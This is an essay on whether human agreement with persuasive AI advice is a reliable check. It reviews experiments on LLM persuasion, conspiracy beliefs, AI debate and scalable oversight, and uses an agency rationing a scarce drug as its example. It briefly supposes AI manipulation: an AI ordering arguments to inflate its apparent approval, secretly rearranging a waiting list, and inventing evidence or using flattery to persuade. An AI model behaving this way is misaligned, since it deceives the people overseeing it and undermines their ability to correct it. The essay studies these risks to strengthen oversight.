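Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an experiment built around a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won bonuses. The last column of this table divides the first percentage by the second:

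| Who the quiz takers talked to | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 30% | 2.4 |
| A human persuader | 78% | 38% | 2.1 |
| The AI | 82% | 45% | 1.8 |

People who took the quiz alone never heard anyone's answer, so their row shows how often they would have agreed with one by coincidence. Their agreement is the strongest evidence in the table. The AI made people more accurate when it argued for the right answer, but it also persuaded many of them of wrong ones, and agreement after talking with it was weaker evidence.

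If the AI's answers are right 80 percent of the time, an answer that a solo quiz taker disagreed with would still be right 63 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for an answer that someone rejected after hearing the AI argue for it. Disagreement after hearing the AI's argument is therefore slightly better evidence of a mistake. But people who talked to the AI rejected only 55 percent of the wrong answers, while people working alone rejected 70 percent.

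These percentages are approximate because about a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. On the forecasts, the persuaders argued for or against the recent trend, which continued in 14 of 18 cases. Without these questions, the ratio is 2.4 for the AI and 3.2 for human persuaders.

### Changing the minds of people who disagree

Many quiz takers who agreed with a right answer already knew it, so the ratios overstate how well persuasion tracked the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only people who began with the opposite answer to the one the AI defended. Across four experiments, students and online participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed some of these questions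 for up to five minutes with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which the researchers had told to defend a particular answer.

| Conversations in which the person first disagreed | Won over to a true answer | Won over to a false answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations with an AI | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
| Person 50% confident at first (estimate) | 83% | 82% | 1.0 |
| Person 90% confident at first (estimate) | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |
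| AI persuaders in the last experiment | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Human persuaders in the last experiment | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |

If the director was 80 percent confident in an answer, learning that the AI had persuaded a doubter to accept it should raise his confidence only to about 82 percent.

The AI was clearly better at leading people to true answers than to false ones only when they started out confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to talk out of their answers. Confidence was a poor guide to truth, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. But people who know something about a question can test an argument against what they know. When people knew little, the AI could lead them to a false answer as easily as to a true one. People tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, so the 50 percent row may be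 closer to ordinary use.

The human persuaders in the last experiment were less successful than the AI, and a larger share of their success came when they were right. They did especially badly when they had to defend a false answer they had themselves rejected. This difference between human and AI persuaders could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that the director learns less from an overseer's agreement when the AI is very good at arguing.

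Arguing with the AI may have helped people catch some of its mistakes. In one of the experiments, some participants received a single line claiming which answer was correct, while others had a full conversation. Among participants who never learned the right answers, the one-line hints persuaded 25 percent of doubters when the suggested answer was true and 32 percent when it was false, while conversations persuaded 81 percent and 48 percent. Some of this contrast may reflect growing trust, because in these rounds each adviser was either always right or always wrong. But Jones and colleagues also found that some false answers are hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine. When the researchers told the AI to argue for day five, it conceded in 54 percent of conversations.

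Reading an explanation without being able to argue back seems to help less. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw its explanation. A neutrally worded explanation led people to follow the AI more often but didn't make them significantly more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. An agency that required its AI to give a paragraph of reasons for each verdict might therefore get its officials to approve more verdicts without making their decisions more accurate.

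### Talking people into conspiracy theories and out of them

Few people care about the answers to quiz questions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied beliefs that matter more to people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. According to an automated fact-check, about nine in ten of the theories were false.

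When GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory, belief in it fell by 12.9 points on average. When it argued for one, belief rose by 11.9 points, so the true side had almost no advantage. The results were similar with a version of the model that had no safeguards. In both experiments, people who heard the case for the conspiracy theory gave the AI's arguments higher ratings for strength than people who heard the case against it.

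These are average changes in belief, so they can't be used directly in Goldman's ratio, which requires a count of people who accepted a conclusion. If we count only people whose belief moved by at least 40 points, the version without safeguards persuaded 16 percent of people when it argued against a theory and 7 percent when it argued for one, a ratio of 2.3. True arguments therefore produced large changes of mind more often than false ones, even though the averages were about equal. This would reassure the director if the official started out firmly opposed to the AI's rationing rule, because a false argument would seldom move her far enough to approve it. But if she was already close to approving it, a small change in belief would be enough.

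In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as good at lowering belief in the conspiracy theory (11.0 points), but raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to make the case and often argued against it. When it did make the case, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as without the instruction. As Allen and colleagues found, true statements can support a false conclusion. Such an instruction would probably restrain an AI less on moral questions, because it can argue for putting the young first without the invented evidence that many conspiracy theories need.

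Newer models differed widely in whether they would argue for conspiracy theories. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build models that resist instructions to mislead. This resistance protects an overseer from someone who tries to deceive her with the AI, but not from an AI with mistaken values, which would believe its arguments were right and so wouldn't refuse to make them.

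Costello and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to undo. After a second conversation in which the AI corrected its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction depended on someone knowing which claims were false. If the AI has persuaded the official that equal worth matters only for breaking ties, no fact-check can show her that this is wrong.

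People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When it argued for one, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any of the models, even where belief rose by more than 20. An official who has to defend her decision publicly might be similarly cautious, though these posts were hypothetical and she would have the agency's AI to help her write the defense.

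### Is the AI persuading people with evidence?

One could be more optimistic if people change their minds because an AI gives them evidence and arguments, since they are then at least responding to the right kind of thing. They might still be misled sometimes, as conscientious jurors are. Their agreement would be worthless as a check if the AI had instead flattered them or exploited their weaknesses.

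The best support for this view comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues, and compared several strategies with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

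The studies by Landes and colleagues fit this picture in one respect, since absurd reasons backfired. An official who was open to evidence and put off by nonsense would be a reasonable choice to run a rationing policy.

But claims can persuade people whether or not they are true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. More generally, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so nobody could have checked 25 claims. People may have been impressed by how much evidence there seemed to be, which is closer to trusting a speaker who seems well informed than to assessing an argument.

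The falsehoods themselves may not have helped persuade people. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. Even if falsehoods didn't help, that is limited reassurance, because it would mean that people gave a false claim about as much weight as a true one.

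Flattery may also persuade people more than the optimistic view allows. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, the odds that the AI won the person over were about two and a half times as high when it flattered them in its first message. The researchers didn't randomize flattery, so it may not have caused the AI's success. But an official who disagrees with the AI about the drug should probably be on her guard if it tells her she has raised an excellent point.

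Jones and colleagues also found that participants who said they knew a lot about a subject were no harder to persuade than the rest, but those who enjoyed thinking hard were. The analysis didn't show that people who enjoyed thinking hard were better at telling true answers from false ones. Their resistance therefore doesn't necessarily make them better overseers, because someone who merely resists persuasion will reject good verdicts as well as bad ones.

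### Questions without an answer key

The director can't learn from these ratios how often the official would accept true and false moral conclusions. Jones and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their results extend to ethics and politics, where people often hold strong views that are part of who they are. An official who is certain that every patient matters equally may be as hard to persuade as the people who were confidently right about physics. She can also judge for herself whether older people have had their fair share of life, while a student who has never studied physics has little basis for judging an AI's explanation of acceleration.

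In other ways moral questions are likely to be harder. Doing the arithmetic exposes a false answer about sourdough, but a mistaken view about rationing may never be exposed, because a capable speaker can defend it without contradiction. In *MoReBench*, for example, experts wrote equally good reasoning for opposite sides of the dilemmas.

People also learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answers. In one experiment, an AI defended either four right answers or four wrong ones, then tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they were confident in. When participants had seen the correct answer after each round, the AI persuaded 21 percent of them if it had been wrong every time and 67 percent if it had been right. Without that feedback, it persuaded 48 percent if it had been wrong and 38 percent if it had been right, a difference that could be due to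 chance. The official doesn't get that feedback. If AdviceAI's potted plants didn't make people more cautious about its next piece of moral advice, a subtle bias against older patients is unlikely to.

Researchers can learn something about the ratio of people's acceptance rate for true conclusions to their rate for false ones, even without knowing which conclusions are true. Suppose an agency has its AI argue to one group of officials that the young should get the drug first, and to a similar group that age should make no difference. In the first group 80 percent accept the AI's conclusion, and in the second 60 percent do. The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one is false. If putting the young first is right, the ratio for this question is 80/60, or about 1.3. If ignoring age is right, it is 60/80, or 0.75, and the officials' agreement counts slightly against the AI's conclusion.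 In both cases the ratio is close to 1, so agreement after such a conversation is weak evidence.

The second study by Landes and colleagues came close to this design, because GPT-4o's advice moved people in both directions on the same dilemmas. It moved them about 18 points toward the self-interested option but only 6 to 11 toward the altruistic one. People in the first study had rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 on average, compared with 39 for the self-interested advice. The difference in movement may just reflect where people started, since someone who already thinks you should keep a promise to your uncle can't move much further in that direction. Even so, advice that people in the first study generally considered poor changed people's answers in the second.

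A lopsided result would be harder to interpret. If 95 percent of officials accepted the argument for ignoring age and only 5 percent accepted the argument for putting the young first, the AI clearly couldn't talk them into just anything. But the percentages would be the same whether the officials had recognized the right answer or had all brought the same prejudice to the conversation.

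## What would make the check more independent?

The official's agreement can depend on the AI in three ways. The AI selects the considerations she reads, it presents them more or less persuasively, and it may have shaped the standards she judges them by. Most proposals for reducing this dependence deal with only one or two of these.

### Writing down a verdict first

The easiest proposal is for the official to write down who should get the drug, with every consideration she can think of, before she opens the AI's answer. The AI can't have influenced that one verdict through what it selected or how it presented it. If her list includes equal worth and the danger of a precedent, she will notice that the AI mentions neither. The director also gets two opinions from her instead of one.

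An experiment on Covid-19 claims suggests how much the first opinion can be worth. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. In 448 sessions, a participant judged whether a claim was true, questioned a single AI adviser, and then judged the claim again. The adviser argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned to it at random. Their percentages give these counts:

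| First answer | Final answer | Sessions | How often the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | Same as the AI's | 194 | 62% |
| Different | Same as the AI's | 133 | 47% |
| Same as the AI's | Different | 31 | 45% |
| Different | Different | 90 | 23% |

The AI was right in 49 percent of all sessions, and it was no more likely to be right when it persuaded someone to change their answer. A director who saw only the final answers would treat all 327 agreements alike, and the AI was right in 56 percent of them. If he also saw the first answers, he could give weight to the 194 agreements that were there from the start and almost none to the 133 that came after a change of mind.

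Everyone in the study gave a first answer, so the study can't show whether answering first makes people more careful or just more stubborn. A bigger problem is that an overseer's first verdict is only as independent as her standards. If six months of conversations have taught her to think about rationing in terms of years of life, she will put years of life at the top of her list before the AI writes its argument.

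### Asking people who have not talked to the AI

The agency could ask people who have never discussed rationing with the AI to look for considerations it left out, or to judge its case themselves. The AI hasn't shaped these people's standards, and they haven't yet seen the reasons it selected.

Looking for omissions is the easier job, because only one person has to succeed. If each outsider has a 30 percent chance of thinking of the precedent, and they work separately, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of five will think of it. The official can then evaluate the point herself. This stops working if the outsiders share a blind spot. Five healthy 30-year-olds might all miss something that a 75-year-old patient would mention.

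Judging the case is harder, because people who judge independently can still be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Before reading any arguments, people picked the true statement from a pair 41 percent of the time in one group and 52 percent in another. Majority votes that combined answers from both groups were right 43 percent of the time. After reading a debate between two AIs, the groups were right 58 and 63 percent of the time, and the majority votes were right 63 percent of the time.

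Arithmetic explains why voting made so little difference. If three independent judges are each right 58 percent of the time, their majority is right 62 percent of the time, but if each is right 42 percent of the time, their majority is right only 38 percent of the time. So a vote among outsiders helps if they are each right more than half the time, and makes errors more likely if they are right less often than that. Outsiders may well be right more than half the time about rationing, since the Londoners in the workshops needed no technical knowledge to see that older people's lives matter, but nobody has measured this.

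In that study, one set of participants read a debate and then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63 to 62 percent. The agency could therefore collect the outsiders' verdicts separately and skip the meeting.

Choosing people who know the AI's argument well would spoil the sample. Suppose the argument has five steps and each convinces 80 percent of the people who reach it. Only a third of readers accept all five. The others stop at different steps, each of which convinces most of the people who reach it. To those who reach the end, the argument will seem to have survived every objection, although two-thirds of readers rejected it. Choosing outsiders at random avoids this problem, but people who have never taken moral advice from any AI may become hard to find.

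### Hearing both sides from the same AI

The official could ask the AI to make the best case for putting the young first and then, with equal effort, the best case for ignoring age. This reduces the problem of selection, because she would probably read about equal worth, past contributions and the precedent. The agency could also learn how easily presentation sways her.

Some people are persuaded by whatever they read last. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and his opinion kept changing this way for several more rounds.

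An agency could test for this with the scarce drug. Suppose 100 officials read both cases, and half of them read the case for the young last. Of that half, 80 percent favor the young, compared with 40 percent of those who read it first. If nobody is swayed toward a case by reading it first, then about 40 percent would favor the young in either order, 20 percent would oppose the rule in either order, and 40 percent would side with whichever case they read last. An AI that always put the case for its own verdict last could then report that 80 percent of officials agreed with it, even though about half of those would have disagreed if they had read the cases in the opposite order.

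Earlier work had found that judges can favor the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had both AIs write their arguments at the same time. They also produced a second version of every debate with the arguments swapped.

It is hard to check whether the AI put equal effort into both cases. It might write four vivid paragraphs about a dying 20-year-old and four flat ones about the dignity of the old. The agency could show the second case to people who oppose age limits and ask whether they would have put it better. Equal effort can also mislead, because a skillful case for selling the drug to the highest bidder might make the choice look close even though the policy is indefensible. Even if both cases are excellent, the official still weighs them by standards she may have learned from the AI.

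### New cases and planted flaws

The agency can test the official instead of changing what the AI writes. For example, it could ask her to apply the AI's reason to cases the AI never discussed, which draws on the abilities that Hills associates with moral understanding. Suppose she accepts that the drug should go first to whoever would gain the most years. Women live longer than men on average, so the same reason would put a woman ahead of a man of the same age. It would also put patients from rich districts ahead of patients from poor ones.

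If someone can't accept what the AI's reason implies in a particular case, she has found an objection that the AI left out. A well-chosen case can therefore partly make up for the AI's choice of what to present. If she hadn't noticed this implication before, she had probably been repeating the AI's argument without thinking it through.

There is little evidence on how well people apply what they learn from an AI's argument to a new question. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues had people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a related one. For example, someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed might read a debate about American policy toward them in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People were right 58 percent of the time, about as often as those who answered the question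 the AIs had debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But people would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing, and the margin of error ran from 49 to 67 percent, so the benefit may not have transferred at all.

The agency could also plant flaws in some of the AI's arguments before the official reads them. It might change a survival figure, count the same years of life under two headings, or delete equal worth from a balanced list. If she approves 18 of 20 unaltered arguments and 8 of 20 altered ones, her acceptance rates are 90 and 40 percent, a ratio of 2.25, and the director can learn something from her approval. If she approves 17 of the altered ones, the ratio is about 1.06 and he learns almost nothing from it. The agency can run this test without knowing who should get the drug.

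But people can plant only the flaws they recognize. If everyone at the agency has come to undervalue old people, nobody will think to plant an argument that undervalues them and mark it as defective. So the agency can use these tests to check whether the official is reading critically, but not whether its own standards are sound.

### Two AIs arguing against each other

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides who is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can get correct answers to any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

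This is possible because the debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge has only one small point to check. If one AI exaggerates how well the drug works in young patients, its opponent can point to the line in the trial data that contradicts the claim, and the official has to read only that line.

An opponent also has a motive to mention whatever the other side leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people questioned a single adviser in an earlier experiment, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Debate thus mainly addresses how evidence is selected, and it may also help with how it is presented, since each side faces an equally skilled opponent.

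Two experiments have compared debate with a single AI adviser that was assigned the right answer about half the time:

| Study | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |

In the Covid-19 study, debate helped mostly by protecting people from bad arguments. Participants with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 23 percent of sessions with a single adviser and 9 percent of debates. For skeptical participants, debate's advantage over a single adviser was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Part of the second study's seemingly larger increase, from 41 to 58 percent, only brought people who had started with false beliefs up to the level of a coin toss.

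Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI may not work. When Carro and colleagues did this without giving the models any particular beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. Stronger debaters are another concern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

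None of this shows that debate leads people to better moral conclusions. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, point out that researchers validate debate by checking the winner against a known answer, which a contested moral question doesn't have. Studies of debate on ambiguous moral questions have examined factors such as prior beliefs and the rules of the exchange, but not whether the verdicts were justifiable. In factual debates, the AI defending the wrong answer also tends to be less persuasive and sometimes concedes. An AI arguing for years of life against equal worth may never have that disadvantage, even if its side is wrong, because there are so many arguments for it to use.

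Some arguments also have flaws that nobody can find. Suppose one AI supports the young with a statistical model that has 200 steps. The opposing AI is sure the total is wrong but can't find the mistake. If only one step is wrong and the official checks one at random, she has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error. Otherwise the argument looks just like a sound one. Researchers call these "obfuscated arguments". A moral version might lead the official through a long series of cases, each hardly different from the last, to a conclusion she would have rejected at the start. Carro and colleagues mention a theoretical method from 2025 for reducing the problem.

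The two debaters may also omit the same things, because in both experiments they were copies of one model. The AI arguing against age limits will mention equal worth because that helps it win, but it can't use a point that its training has made it overlook. Suppose each AI fails one time in five to ask whether the agency turned older patients away in the past. Both will miss this in 4 percent of debates if their failures are independent, and in 20 percent if they always fail together.

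Debaters also have no reason to raise points that help neither side. An AI that must defend favoring the young and one that must defend ignoring age both gain nothing by suggesting that the agency buy more doses. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also acknowledges that the simple form of debate assumes the debaters will really oppose each other.

Using models from different companies may help. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 percent of the time and a wrong one 9 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, they gave up a right answer 11 percent of the time and a wrong one 28 percent, so discussion now favored the truth. The researchers had told the judges what to believe at the start, so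 real disagreements may go differently. Different models may also have learned about rationing from much the same books.

The official decides who wins the debate, no matter who argues. If she already thinks equal worth matters only for breaking ties, she will probably decide in favor of the young even if the debate is perfectly fair.

### An adviser that only asks questions

Lara and Deckers have proposed AI advisers that question people instead of telling them what to do. Landes and colleagues call these "Socratic" and consider them the most promising design, for much the same reason that Jäger prefers Socratic authorities. With no verdict to copy, the official has to reach one herself, which also keeps her in practice. Landes and colleagues warn that people who merely follow an AI's moral advice will go back to where they started once they lose access to it. The director could test for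 this by taking the AI away for a week and seeing whether the official can still make and explain these decisions.

But choosing questions is also a form of selection. Suppose the AI asks the official how many years each patient would gain, whether a 75-year-old has already had a full life, and which rule she would have chosen at birth. It never asks what she would say to a patient she turned away because of his age. She will probably favor the young, and she will think she worked it out for herself. In one way this is worse than a bare verdict, because the director won't know her conclusion came from the AI.

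One way to make the check more independent is to choose the questions before anyone knows what the AI will argue. Henselmans and colleagues use a scheme from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who sorted everyday arguments into types and gave each type its own critical questions. For an argument that a policy would have good results, one such question is whether it would also have bad ones. An official who asked the AI this about its years-of-life argument might well hear about the danger of a precedent.

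They tried this on nine models, using 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. An AI judge identified the type of argument a model had used and asked it the matching questions, and two AI judges then scored its replies. The models mostly defended themselves well. Their most common failure was to give reasons that were relevant but not sufficient for the conclusion. Eight of the models had reasoning that could be analyzed, and each of them used a different type of argument in its answer than in its prior reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. In those cases, an official who questioned only the answer would have been testing an argument that may not have produced the verdict.

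This method catches contradictions and false premises but not mistaken values, because the researchers designed it so that a model could score well from very different moral starting points. They also used AI judges throughout, so we don't yet know whether people would learn as much from the replies.

### What developers ask of their models

Most of these proposals need the AI to cooperate, for instance by arguing honestly against its own view. Developers have begun to write down what they expect of a model that disagrees with people. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

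The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a section on human correction in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI tells its GPT models that their judgment may be wrong even when they are confident, and that it doesn't take priority over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing them. The models must cooperate with authorized people who monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and must not hide or falsify relevant information. A model that disagrees with such a decision should raise its concerns through proper channels where they exist.

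OpenAI also objects to a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants or what future society should choose, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT may point out consequences a person has overlooked and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide after more thought as a decision she has already made. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), GPT should also approach questions objectively by default, and not adopt a perspective because it thinks the person wants to hear it.

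Anthropic gives a similar reason for human control in Claude's constitution, but Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI relies mainly on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

These instructions protect the official's power to overrule the AI better than they protect her ability to tell when she should. Suppose GPT thinks she is wrong to ignore age. If it follows the Model Spec, it will tell her that she has overlooked the years young patients would gain and help her think about it, rather than secretly rearrange the waiting list. That is much better than sabotage, but the AI has still chosen the argument, which could persuade her whether or not it is right. The rule against hiding relevant information doesn't obviously help if the AI sincerely thinks equal worth is irrelevant. Both companies also say that their models don't always behave as these documents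 describe.

### Refusing to be persuaded

If the official can't tell good arguments from bad ones, perhaps she should stop letting them persuade her. Alexander reached this conclusion about ancient history. He finally stopped believing Velikovsky after reading other unorthodox historians, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so he decided that he was gullible about the subject. He now sides with the professors and won't change his mind even when he can't answer an argument. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness".

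Alexander defends this policy with the same reasoning as Goldman's ratio. If false arguments sound just as convincing to you as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion, and you should keep your earlier belief. The policy removes the influence of presentation, and most of the influence of selection, because you ignore the argument altogether. Alexander mostly trusts his own reason, and applies the policy only to very carefully constructed arguments, of a kind known to be deceptive, in fields he knows little about.

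Some of his readers thought he had given up too easily. One replied that you can often check a strange claim without being an expert, by looking at how many people were in a study or redoing the arithmetic. Another said that the real danger in believing a single argument is trusting its maker not to have left out relevant evidence, and that you can suspend judgment until you have read the replies. Both suggestions are good for checking the drug's survival figures, but they are less useful for deciding how much equal worth should count, since the official could read replies for years without finding one that settles the question.

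The policy blocks good arguments as well as bad ones, which is a serious drawback. Suppose the official has never taken old age seriously, and the AI correctly explains to her why she should. If she admits that she can't fault the argument but changes nothing, older patients will continue to suffer because of her caution. Alexander recognizes the problem. He thinks that people without this defense are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. The moral views he would have her fall back on might include such a mistake.

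She could let arguments change her mind only as much as her record of judging them justifies. Suppose she is like the doubters in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whom an AI persuaded of true answers only slightly more often than of false ones (81 percent against 71). If she starts out 30 percent confident that she has been undervaluing older patients, then finding herself persuaded should raise her confidence to only about 33 percent. That may be enough reason to ask some people who haven't heard the argument what they think, but it isn't enough to reverse a policy, and she still has to decide who gets the drug this week.
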